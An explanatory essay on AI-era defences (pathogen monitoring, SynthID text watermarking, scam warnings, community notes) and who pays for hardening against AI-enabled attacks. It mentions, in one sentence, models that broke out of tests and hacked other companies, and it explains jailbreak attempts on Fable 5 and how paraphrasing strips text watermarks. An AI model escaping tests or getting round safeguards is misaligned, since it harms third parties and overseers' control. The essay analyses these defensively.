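A more direct solution would be software that predicts what a sequence does, whether or not it resembles anything on a list. AI News reports that Google DeepMind describes this as an open technical challenge. Such software would also have to avoid false alarms. If a company handles 10,000 harmless orders a week and the software wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have to investigate 100 orders a week.

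### Vaccines and treatments

AI probably helps most with vaccines and drugs before an outbreak begins. The Covid-19 vaccine took two days to design partly because scientists had spent years studying related viruses. For many other pathogens, nobody knows which part a vaccine should imitate.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Google says it helped scientists determine the first full-length structure of Pfs48/45, a protein that could form the basis of a malaria vaccine. More than 10,000 publications on infectious disease have cited AlphaFold in five years, which shows that scientists use it widely but doesn't measure how many treatments have resulted.

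Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US plans to use AlphaFold 3 to design antibodies that work against all filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola. If it succeeds, doctors might already have a treatment when a new filovirus appears.

Google's sister company Isomorphic Labs has set up a unit that would use its drug design system to look for treatments for new outbreaks. The system may be very good, but outsiders can't easily check. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that the company keeps the system private. When Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, it had not yet disclosed a molecule or tested one in people, according to BioSpace's *AI-Fueled Isomorphic Bags $2.1B, the Second Largest Biotech Round Ever*.

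Any drug that AI designs would still need trials, a factory and a regulator's approval. Google DeepMind therefore advises US policymakers to keep factories ready for quick activation, set up clinical trial networks in advance and speed up regulation. In an emergency, those measures could save far more time than designing the drug faster.

### Reporting infections without giving up privacy

Google has already helped to build something like the infection-reporting system that the paper proposes. In May 2020, Google and Apple released a system for exposure notification that health agencies could use in their own apps:

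1. Each phone sends out random codes over Bluetooth, changes them often, and remembers the codes it receives from phones nearby.
2. A user who tests positive can choose to upload the codes their phone has sent.
3. Other phones download the list and compare it with the codes they have received.
4. If a phone finds a match that lasted long enough at close range, it warns its owner.

The comparison takes place on the phone, so the health agency doesn't learn who met whom.

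The best evidence comes from England and Wales. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant et al., 2021) covers the last three months of 2020, when about 28% of the population regularly used the app, and gives two estimates of the infections the app prevented. The first, about 284,000, comes from a model of how the app's warnings changed behaviour. The second, about 594,000, comes from comparing areas with different levels of app use, which may also have differed in other ways. Both estimates suggest a real benefit, but they differ so much that its size is uncertain.

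The benefit depends heavily on how many people use the app, since both people in an encounter need it. If users and non-users mixed at random, 28% uptake would cover about 8% of encounters (0.28²), and 60% uptake would cover 36%.

The system also needs tests. Users in England and Wales could trigger warnings only after a positive result, which kept pranksters from sending thousands of people home. There may be no test in the first weeks of a new disease, and a system based on reported symptoms would raise many false alarms during an ordinary flu season. The app's privacy protections also prevent officials from using it to see where an outbreak is spreading.

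None of this required advanced AI. AI might improve the estimates of personal risk, but people would still have to install the app and be able to afford to stay at home. England and Wales closed their app in April 2023, so health agencies would have to recruit users again in a new pandemic.

### What Google and its rivals have built

In July 2026, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs presented a joint biosecurity programme with more than 15 partnerships. It only partly matches the 2025 paper:

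| Tool | In the 2025 paper | Google's own work by late 2026 | Who has to run it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the news | Yes | None announced in the programme | Research groups, health agencies | Health agencies |
| Sequencing sewage | Yes | More accurate sequencing; pathogen analysis under study | Laboratories, sewage works | Local and national health agencies |
| Reporting infections | Yes | Exposure notification, from 2020 | Health agencies, phone users | People who receive a warning |
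| Screening DNA orders | No | Watermark under study | DNA companies | Their staff, and police if necessary |
| Vaccines and treatments | No | AlphaFold in wide use; Isomorphic's unit set up | Drug companies, hospitals | Regulators, health services |

Google worked with the sequencing company Pacific Biosciences to make sequencing more accurate using AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and improves algorithms. This could eventually make monitoring cheaper, but AI News describes it as research that is still a long way from a working alarm system in poorer countries. The programme also includes a $7 million pledge for infectious disease research in Asia, which is less than the estimated yearly cost of the most sensitive monitoring at a single site in Southern California.

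OpenAI has a similar programme. It introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, in April 2026 and began offering it to vetted biodefence groups a month later. Its plan covers early warning, vaccines and diagnostics. It relies on early access for trusted organisations, as Google's Fairwind Program does for cyber defence. Google has the stronger record in biology because scientists have used AlphaFold for years. OpenAI's plan is broader, since it also covers masks and clean air, but much of it describes work the company intends to support.

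OpenAI says people should judge its work by results such as earlier warnings and more effective treatments. Such results are a better standard than the number of partnerships, but the plan sets no targets or budget. Both companies could measure some results without waiting for a pandemic. For example, researchers could add harmless genetic material to sewage at a few secret sites and record how many days pass before a health department confirms the signal and decides what to do.

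## Tools against scams and synthetic media

Suppose a woman gets a call from someone who sounds like her grandson. He says he is in hospital abroad and needs $3,000 before the surgeon will operate. One tool might show that a computer generated the voice. Another might show that the hospital has no such patient. A third might persuade her to hang up and ring her grandson before she pays. The first shows where content came from, the second whether it is true, and the third stops a person from being deceived. People often confuse these aims, but a tool can achieve one of them without helping with the others:

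| Content | Made with AI? | True? | Likely to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital leaflet with a generated drawing | Yes | Yes | No |
| An old flood photo with today's date in the caption | No | No | Yes |
| The grandson's cloned voice | Yes | No | Yes |
| A message that a scammer typed in a bank's name | No | No | Yes |

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper gives SynthID, a watermark that shows where content came from, as its example of an anti-scam tool. But content's origin doesn't show whether it is deceptive. Even a perfect detector of AI content would flag a harmless AI-generated leaflet and miss a misleading flood photo or a fraudulent bank message made without AI. The paper's example of a tool against misinformation, "community notes for the entire internet", addresses whether content is true.

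### Steering the choice of words

SynthID marks images by slightly changing their pixels, and text by steering the choice of words. Dathathri, See and colleagues introduced the text method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*, 2024).

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID replaces this random pick with a knockout tournament:

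1. The system combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a number called a seed.
2. It uses the seed to give every token a score of 0 or 1 for each round. Without the key, the scores look like coin tosses.
3. It draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear more than once.
4. It pairs the candidates, and the one with the higher score goes through. Ties are random.
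5. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

Suppose the model has written "The nurse was very", and the system draws "kind", "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". In the first round, "kind" scores 0 and the other two score 1, so "friendly" and "helpful" go through. In the second round, "friendly" scores 0 and "helpful" scores 1, so the text continues with "helpful". If the four preceding words had been different, "kind" might have won. On average, each word stays as likely as the model made it, so readers don't notice anything.

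The detector needs the key but not the model. It calculates each token's score from the four tokens before it, then averages the scores. Ordinary text averages about 0.5 because scores of 0 and 1 are equally likely. Marked text averages more because tokens with a score of 1 were more likely to be chosen.

### How certainty grows with length

Take a tournament with a single round. If both candidates are the same word, the winner scores 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both have 0, which makes three-quarters of the time. When the candidates differ with probability *d*, the winner's expected score is therefore

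1/2 + *d*/4

The watermark works only where the model has more than one plausible next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Newton's *Principia*, where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". There, *d* is close to zero and the watermark adds no detectable signal.

If *d* is 0.4, about 60% of the tokens in a marked text score 1, compared with 50% in ordinary text. Over *N* tokens the expected gap is 0.1*N*, while the typical random variation in ordinary text is only √*N*/2. Dividing one by the other gives 0.2√*N* standard deviations. *TextSeal* (2026) tests for SynthID with a measure of this kind. If the detector may wrongly flag 1% of ordinary texts, the results are roughly:

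| Tokens | Expected 1s, ordinary text | Expected 1s, marked text | Gap in standard deviations | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 15 | 1 | 9% |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 2 | 37% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 2.8 | 70% |
| 400 | 200 | 240 | 4 | 96% |

Doubling the gap takes four times as much text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. More rounds give more evidence per token, but each round leaves less choice for the next, so later rounds add less.

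A typical scam text message is about as long as the first row. According to the United Nations University, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content doesn't cover texts under 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

### What the tests measured

The *Nature* study used nearly 20 million responses from Gemini, Google's chatbot, to test whether the watermark makes answers worse. Users gave marked and unmarked answers a thumbs-up almost equally often, with a difference of 0.01% that could easily be chance. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection separately, on smaller public models, and found that SynthID did better than the best earlier methods. Google then began marking the text that Gemini writes.

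Independent results are weaker. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version on two public models. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector recognised 39% of watermarked texts with 200 tokens and 56% to 59% of those with 400. It did hardly better than chance on code, which leaves little choice of words.

OpenAI has developed its own watermarking method, textGrain. In the company's tests on psychology texts, the detector recognised about 80% of passages at 200 tokens and 95% at 400 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The main weakness is that detection drops to 17% after 25% of the words change. These figures and the earlier ones come from different models and texts, so they don't show that textGrain is better.

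*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reported the worst results, using a version of SynthID from a research toolkit. The detector recognised only 20% of marked texts and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones, including a standard sentence from typing tests. At that false-alarm rate, a school that checked 1,000 honest essays would accuse about 54 students. Paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts that the detector had recognised.

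Google's own version may do better, but outsiders can't check. The same is true of the version of SynthID that Anthropic began putting into new Claude models in August 2026. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders also can't verify Anthropic's assurance that the watermark doesn't identify users. A company could secretly give each customer a different key, then trace a text to a customer by finding which key matches.

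Images have much more room for a mark than text does. A 512-by-512 image has over 260,000 pixels, while a short message may have 25 tokens. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on the image version, tested 10,000 images under 30 common alterations. With the worst alterations, a variant for partner companies still recognised 99.72% of marked images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 83.37% for the next best method (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). These are Google's own measurements, but the advantage over text is so large that it is probably real.

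### Who can check what

By October 2026, Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. In May the totals were 100 billion and 60,000 years. People now make over a million checks a day through Google Search, Chrome and the Gemini app.

In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) announced a free website where anyone can upload a file for checking. It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, the chip company Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Apple is due to join. The site doesn't accept text, and its terms forbid bulk checking by software. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and organisations use its text detector.

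A positive result shows that AI made or edited the file, but not which. Someone could therefore take a genuine photo of a bribe, have an AI tool sharpen it, and cite the watermark as evidence that the photo is fake. The site could help the woman on the phone only if she recorded the call and uploaded it before deciding whether to pay.

### Files without a mark

A file without a SynthID watermark may still be AI-generated, because its generator may not use SynthID or heavy editing may have destroyed the mark. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is hard to enforce on open models.

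The usual reply is that wider adoption narrows the gap. Suppose 50 of 100 images are AI-made and the detector recognises 60% of those. It flags 30 images, and 20 of the remaining 70 (29%) are AI-made. If wider adoption raised the recognition rate to 90%, only five of the remaining 55 (9%) would be AI-made. The EU's AI Act supports wider adoption. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, and about 190 organisations have signed the code of practice.

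Companies are also adopting a shared standard called C2PA, under which a camera or program attaches a signed note to a file about how it was made. OpenAI has added these notes to images since 2024. A note can hold more information than a watermark, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot, while a watermark stays in the pixels. OpenAI now uses both for images. C2PA can also help show that a photo is genuine, because some cameras sign the pictures they take. A newspaper could require signed photos from its photographers, but a person answering the phone can't realistically require a signed call.

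I think the reply works for ordinary content but not for scams. The 9% in the example depends on the image coming from a random user, but a scammer can choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark. Wider adoption might help the scammer if people start to treat unmarked files as genuine.

Each company also has its own key for watermarking text, so a checker may need many detectors. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, between them they will wrongly flag about 10%. Nemecek and colleagues want detectors that work together, and outside audits. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

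### Warnings during a scam

A warning during a call can help even when the caller's voice is real. Google introduced Scam Detection for calls on its Pixel phones in 2024. A small language model on the phone analyses the conversation and alerts the user if it resembles a scam, such as when a supposed bank employee demands an urgent transfer. The feature was off by default at launch, so it protected only people who switched it on.

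In 2025, Google began testing another warning in the UK, which appears when someone opens a banking app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller. The user can end the call with one tap or wait 30 seconds before continuing, which gives them time to think. In December 2025, Google said the warning had helped thousands of people end calls that could have cost them a lot of money.

That count doesn't show how many of the callers were scammers, how many people would have hung up anyway, or how many carried on and lost money. A survey that Google commissioned in 2025 found that Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report a week without scam texts. It measured what people remembered receiving, which is weak evidence of how much they lost, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

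To estimate the money saved, Google would need to know what share of phones run the warning, what share of scam calls it detects, and how often it stops people who would otherwise have paid. If those figures are 40%, 70% and 50%, the warning prevents 14% of the scams that would otherwise succeed (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5). Better AI mainly raises the detection rate. The share of phones running the warning depends on phone makers and default settings, and its effect on people depends on whether they trust it over a familiar voice when they are frightened.

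### Community notes, with and without AI

Users of X rate each proposed community note, which appears publicly only if enough people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

Community notes reduce sharing, but they tend to arrive late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimated that reposts fell by about 46% once a note was attached. Over a post's whole life the reduction was under 12%, which implies that about three-quarters of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

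AI could write notes sooner and for more posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested this on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Their system searched the web and X, decided whether it had enough evidence, and wrote 1,614 notes. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
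| Shown publicly | 13% | 18% |
| Rated unhelpful overall | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Fewer AI notes appeared, partly because they came later. X lets AI writers work on a post only after enough users have flagged it, while people can start at once. Notes with few ratings are less likely to qualify. Individual raters preferred the AI notes, by about ten percentage points among political moderates and by less towards both extremes. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored higher, but the difference in how many would have appeared was too small to rule out chance.

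These ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is correct. The AI notes also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where a SynthID check might help the note writer.

Coverage limits the benefit as much as speed does. If notes appeared on 18% of misleading posts and cut sharing of each by 12%, total sharing of misleading posts would fall by about 2%. Doubling coverage and attaching notes when only half of the sharing had happened would raise that to about 8%.

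A browser could show notes beside any web page without the website's consent, but notes for the entire internet would need far more raters. Li and Bakker's experiment used about 37 ratings per note, so a million notes would need about 37 million ratings. AI could rate the notes as well, but a published note would then no longer show that people who usually disagree had found it helpful. Notes in a browser also couldn't do much about scams, which mostly happen in private calls and messages that the public can't see.

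## The objection that hardening shifts risk onto the public

All these tools leave work for people other than the company that built them. The woman has to hang up on a voice she thinks she knows, a volunteer has to review patches, and a hospital has to find an hour without patients. Critics object that AI developers are leaving the public to deal with a danger they helped to create. Different critics have made different parts of this argument. Put together, it runs like this:

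1. AI developers increase the danger by building more capable models.
2. The work and cost of hardening fall on maintainers, operators, taxpayers and patients.
3. These people didn't choose the risk and don't share the profit.
4. If a developer can count on their defences, it has less reason to delay or restrict a model.
5. So hardening shifts risk from developers onto the public.

Developers largely admit that their models increase the danger. In June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model, it wrote that models of this class can make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper. Small organisations may suffer most, because a shortage of skilled attackers used to protect them and AI ends that shortage, as Irregular's *Offense at Scale* also argues.

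The burden of hardening also clearly falls on many others. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the US think tank CSIS, advises that every company that uses software must harden its defences, ideally within months. *The dual use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this burden as a problem. It asks whether schools, hospitals and open-source maintainers will get the defensive AI at all, and argues that anyone who doesn't now lives in a more dangerous environment.

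The point about choice and profit is mostly a reconstruction. A speaker quoted by Cybersecurity Dive came close to it, saying that the US government depends entirely on AI vendors to keep their products from becoming weapons. LawAI, which studies law and AI, wants the costs of harm to fall on those who are responsible for it and best able to prevent it. But hospitals and patients do get some benefits from AI, such as better diagnosis. The objection is strongest for those who get few of these benefits and still have to pay for protection.

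### When better defences make a developer less careful

Moral hazard is economists' term for taking more risk because others bear part of the harm. The idea could apply to societal hardening, though this application is also a reconstruction.

Suppose releasing a model this month instead of next would cause $200 million in extra damage, and waiting would cost the developer $50 million in sales. If courts make the developer pay 40% of the damage, an early release costs it $80 million, so it waits. Now suppose hospitals and utilities harden their systems, which halves the damage to $100 million. The developer's share falls to $40 million, less than the sales it would lose by waiting, so it releases the model early. The public bears the other $60 million as well as the cost of hardening. Without the hardening, the developer would have waited and the public would have avoided this damage.

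The outcome depends on how much of the damage the developer has to pay for:

| Developer's share of damage | Decision before hardening | Decision after hardening | Change in damage borne by the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Release | Release | Falls from $180 million to $90 million |
| 40% | Wait | Release | Rises from zero to $60 million |
| 100% | Wait | Wait | None |

In this example, hardening changes the developer's decision only if the developer's share is between 25% and 50%. A developer that pays for almost nothing will release the model either way, so hardening simply helps the public. Moral hazard is therefore a weaker objection while developers face little liability, although the threat of a damaged reputation or a government ban can also make them cautious. The example also leaves out the protection hardening gives against everyone else's models.

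In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google treats society's defences as a reason to guard the weights of some dangerous models less strictly. This recommendation is about preventing theft, not about whether to release a model, but it shows that a developer can use other people's defences to justify doing less itself.

### Selling protection

Some AI developers also sell protection against attacks that use AI. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" and said it had succeeded. A harsher criticism, reconstructed from such remarks, is that these companies profit twice, first from models that increase the danger and then from tools that reduce it.

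Ordinary security companies also have an interest in exaggerating threats, but they don't usually add to them. An AI developer also knows more than anyone else about what its newest model can do, so customers often have to rely on the seller to tell them how much protection they need. Flynn wrote in the announcement of the Fairwind Program that "spotting weaknesses creates awareness and fear", while finding and fixing them delivers security. Google offers tools for spotting weaknesses and tools for fixing them.

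The tools can be useful despite the conflict of interest. CodeMender's patches remove real flaws, and open-source projects get them free through OSS-Fuzz. But the conflict is a good reason to have outsiders measure both the danger and the benefit. Who pays also matters, because a water utility that buys AI protection because of AI attacks is worse off than before, even if the product works perfectly.

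### Four replies

Supporters of hardening can reply that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever one company does, so the hospital would still face attackers using AI even if Google stopped developing it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* predicts that criminals may be able to misuse any company's frontier model for hacking. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* describes how quickly open-weight models are following. XBOW said GLM-5.2 wasn't the next Mythos but would have been if its developer had released it six months earlier. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 in hacking tests by the British and American AI institutes, though much worse than the newest closed models.

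This is a convincing argument for hardening, but it doesn't settle who should pay. If ten companies each add to a danger, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little. Frontier developers may also help the others catch up. Anthropic blocks attempts to train rival models on Fable's answers because it fears someone could release the copies without safeguards.

A second reply is that the flaws were there before AI. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* says Mythos is forcing people to confront security problems they had long left unaddressed. The companies that sold faulty software and the customers who put off updates share responsibility for those problems. This is fair, but a flaw does little harm while nobody has both the skill and the motive to exploit it. AI can make an old flaw expensive for the hospital even if it had cost nothing before.

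Hardening also protects against attackers who don't use AI, so it would be wrong to charge the whole cost of the hospital's patch to AI developers. Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that people also feared earlier security tools, including fuzzing and the hacking toolkit Metasploit, and that defenders benefited more than attackers each time.

A rough calculation shows how much of the cost might belong to them. Suppose a security upgrade costs a hospital $200,000 a year and prevents all successful attacks. Before AI, the hospital expected to lose $150,000 a year to attacks, so the upgrade wasn't worth buying. If AI doubles the expected loss to $300,000, the upgrade becomes worthwhile. The hospital now pays $200,000 for security instead of losing an expected $150,000 to attacks, so AI has made it $50,000 a year worse off. That is much less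 than the price of the upgrade, but the hospital bears it despite having made a sensible choice.

The last reply is that Google DeepMind's paper proposes hardening in addition to refusals, monitoring, access controls and secure weights. If so, a developer shouldn't need society's defences to justify releasing a model.

### What justified the release of Fable 5

The industry's published rules support that reply. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold and could enable serious harm without them. The forum represents leading AI developers, and each member has published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk.

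The release of Fable 5 is the best-documented decision of this kind. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, it said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Nine weeks later it released Fable 5. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, said the company was now more confident in its safeguards, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

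Anthropic therefore justified the release by pointing to protections in and around the model. Its classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't claim that the world had become safe enough for the model. That claim would have been hard to defend, because open-source maintainers had patched few of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

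Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro likewise doesn't use society's defences to judge the risk. These examples support the reply, but they cover only a few releases. Companies may also have reasons they haven't made public.

A developer can also depend on society's defences without mentioning them. More than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, for Fable 5. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks. Anthropic aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. If it fails to detect one, the hospital has only its own defences.

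### A hospital that cannot afford the upgrade

A rural American hospital might have 25 beds, two IT employees and a scanner that no longer receives updates. It might be unable to afford $1 million for a new scanner, or even $50,000 to put the old one on a separate network.

Reaching today's usual standard might not be enough. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that organisations like this would have to fix flaws faster than today's leading defenders do, because AI will let attackers strike earlier. Hardening other organisations could even lead to more attacks on the hospital, since criminals who can no longer break into banks may look for easier victims.

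None of the four replies helps this hospital much. It makes no difference to the staff that a rival company would have released a similar model, or that the scanner's flaw is 15 years old. A patch would work against every attacker, but the scanner can't install it. Restricting the best models would give the hospital a few more months, but without money it couldn't use that time to prepare.

The hospital would still be wrong to want less hardening overall. It benefits when its email provider blocks more attacks or its next scanner contains a safer image library, and it pays little or nothing extra for either. The objection is therefore a better argument for making someone else pay for hardening than for giving up on it.

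### A release that waits for patches

A developer that holds back a model until its chosen partners have patched their products loses sales to protect other people, which is the opposite of moral hazard. It has a reason to wait because it hopes others can harden their systems. Lawfare supports this kind of managed access as a way to give defenders time.

The benefit depends on which patches the developer waits for. If Microsoft is a partner and repairs Windows, the rural hospital benefits once it installs the update. But waiting doesn't protect the scanner if its manufacturer isn't a partner. LSU's *Shaking Pandora's Box* reports the criticism that limiting Mythos to a few organisations widens the gap between those who can find flaws and those who can fix them. A small company that competes with a partner could also lose customers because it got the model later.

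Waiting for everyone to patch isn't realistic either. In May, maintainers still had to patch 1,499 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and they were patching about 23 a week. At that pace, Anthropic would have had to wait until August 2027. But attackers could download GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits, by mid-September 2026, and keeping Fable back after that would have protected the hospital much less.

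A developer could instead delay release until a fixed share of important operators, such as 80% of large power utilities, had installed the patches. The developer would then have a financial reason to help them, because each month saved would bring another month of sales. Paying for engineers to visit the slowest utilities might be cheaper than waiting. The rule would need a time limit, so that one utility couldn't hold up the release, and an independent count of installations, so that the developer couldn't declare the work finished too soon.

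### Moving the cost back

Governments have tried or proposed several ways to make companies pay more of the cost. These approaches differ in which companies pay and whether they pay before or after an attack.

| Measure | Who would pay | What it could change for the rural hospital | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for AI developers | AI developers | Compensation, if it can prove that a model contributed to the attack | Several US proposals; EU proposal withdrawn |
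| SAFE AI Act | AI developers, and taxpayers for the evaluators | Fewer dangerous releases | Discussion draft |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Safer office equipment, but not a safer scanner | In force, with most duties due from December 2027 |
| 2023 US cybersecurity strategy | Software makers | A better chance of suing over faulty software | Congress passed no liability law |
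| Fund paid by developers | AI developers | Money for protection before an attack | Voluntary contributions only |

#### Liability for AI developers

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as one of the strongest incentives to prevent harm, because it gives companies a financial reason to test for risks before a release. The strength of the incentive depends on the type of liability. Under negligence, the hospital has to show that the developer didn't take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability the developer pays even if it was careful. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains strict liability with the example of companies that use dynamite.

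LawAI also recommends joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any of the responsible parties. Suppose an attack costs the hospital $5 million, a court finds the scanner's manufacturer 60% responsible and an AI developer 40%, and the manufacturer is bankrupt. If each party owed only its own share, the hospital would get only $2 million. Under joint and several liability, it could claim all $5 million from the developer.

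But the hospital would first have to show that the attackers used that developer's model and that the model made a difference. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no records with any company. Even for Fable 5, Anthropic deletes customers' requests after 30 days in almost all cases, so if the hospital discovers the attack after two months, the best evidence may be gone. Liability could make the leading developers more careful, but most victims would still receive nothing from them.

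American lawmakers have proposed several versions. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 Senate bill, covers both developers and the companies that deploy their systems. According to the National Law Review, victims could sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn, even for harm that happened before the law passed. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That could include the hospital, which never signed a contract with the developer. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies but also override state AI laws. Victims in states with stricter laws could then have less protection.

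The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility among the companies involved in an AI system. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap because it treats software as a product. It allows claims by injured people but not by businesses, so a patient injured by a defective scanner might get compensation from its maker, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover its own losses.

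#### The SAFE AI Act

Three members of the US House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The later discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

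The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This fits the cases Jacobs complains about, in which models broke out of tests and hacked other companies, but fits the rural hospital less well. If a criminal tells a model to attack the hospital, the model does what its user intended, so the hospital might have no claim. The power to block a release would probably help the hospital more than the right to sue.

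Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. Even if Congress passed the bill immediately, most measures would not start until the middle of 2028. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, they would by then have overtaken today's best closed models.

#### Duties on software makers

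The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers responsible for the security of software and connected devices they sell in the EU. From 11 December 2027 they will have to design new products securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Security updates will usually have to be free. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

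Volunteers who publish free software outside a business are exempt, but a company that puts their code in its product has to deal with the flaws. If the company writes a fix for the medical image library, it has to share the fix with the maintainer. This addresses the complaint in the FFmpeg dispute that companies rely on volunteers' code and leave the repairs to them, although the maintainer still has to review the fix.

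The law would do little for the old scanner. It doesn't cover medical devices regulated under separate EU rules, and its design and support duties don't apply to products already on the market unless someone substantially changes them. An American hospital would benefit only indirectly, for example if the maker of its router sells the same improved version everywhere. AI developers have to secure the products they sell in the EU, but the law doesn't make them pay for making attacks on other companies' products easier.

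The US National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 called for a similar shift. It argued that individuals, small businesses and local governments carried too much of the burden, which should move to the organisations best able to reduce the risk. The Biden administration wanted a law to stop powerful software makers from using contracts to escape all liability, with some protection from lawsuits for companies that followed secure development practices. Under such a law, the hospital might have been able to sue a supplier that ignored a known flaw for years.

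Congress never passed a law making software companies liable for insecure products. The government tried to use its purchasing power instead, by asking its suppliers to confirm that they developed software securely. In June 2025, President Trump cancelled a plan to make them submit evidence for the government to check. Customers therefore still bear most of the cost when faulty software fails.

#### A fund paid by developers

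A fund could help the hospital before an attack, without requiring it to prove which model anyone had used. So far, developers choose what to give. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered participants $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, and they can turn partners into paying customers. The cash is more useful to maintainers. It is about twice what it would cost to review all the flaws Anthropic had reported that still had no known patch in November.

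Voluntary gifts can stop at any time, and the giver decides who receives them. A compulsory levy would be more reliable. Helping 23,000 weak institutions once, at the same cost per institution as Google.org's cyber clinics, would take about $660 million. A 1% levy on $66 billion of AI revenue would raise that amount. The US already has a fund for oil spills, financed mainly by a tax on each barrel, which can pay for a clean-up when nobody can find the polluter. A hospital attacked by an unknown criminal is in a similar position.

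A flat levy wouldn't make developers more careful, since a company would pay the same for a safe model as for a dangerous one. The rate could rise with a model's measured hacking ability and fall if its safeguards withstand independent tests. Someone other than the developers would have to do the measuring and decide whether the money goes to the hospital's $50,000 network or to more AI credits.
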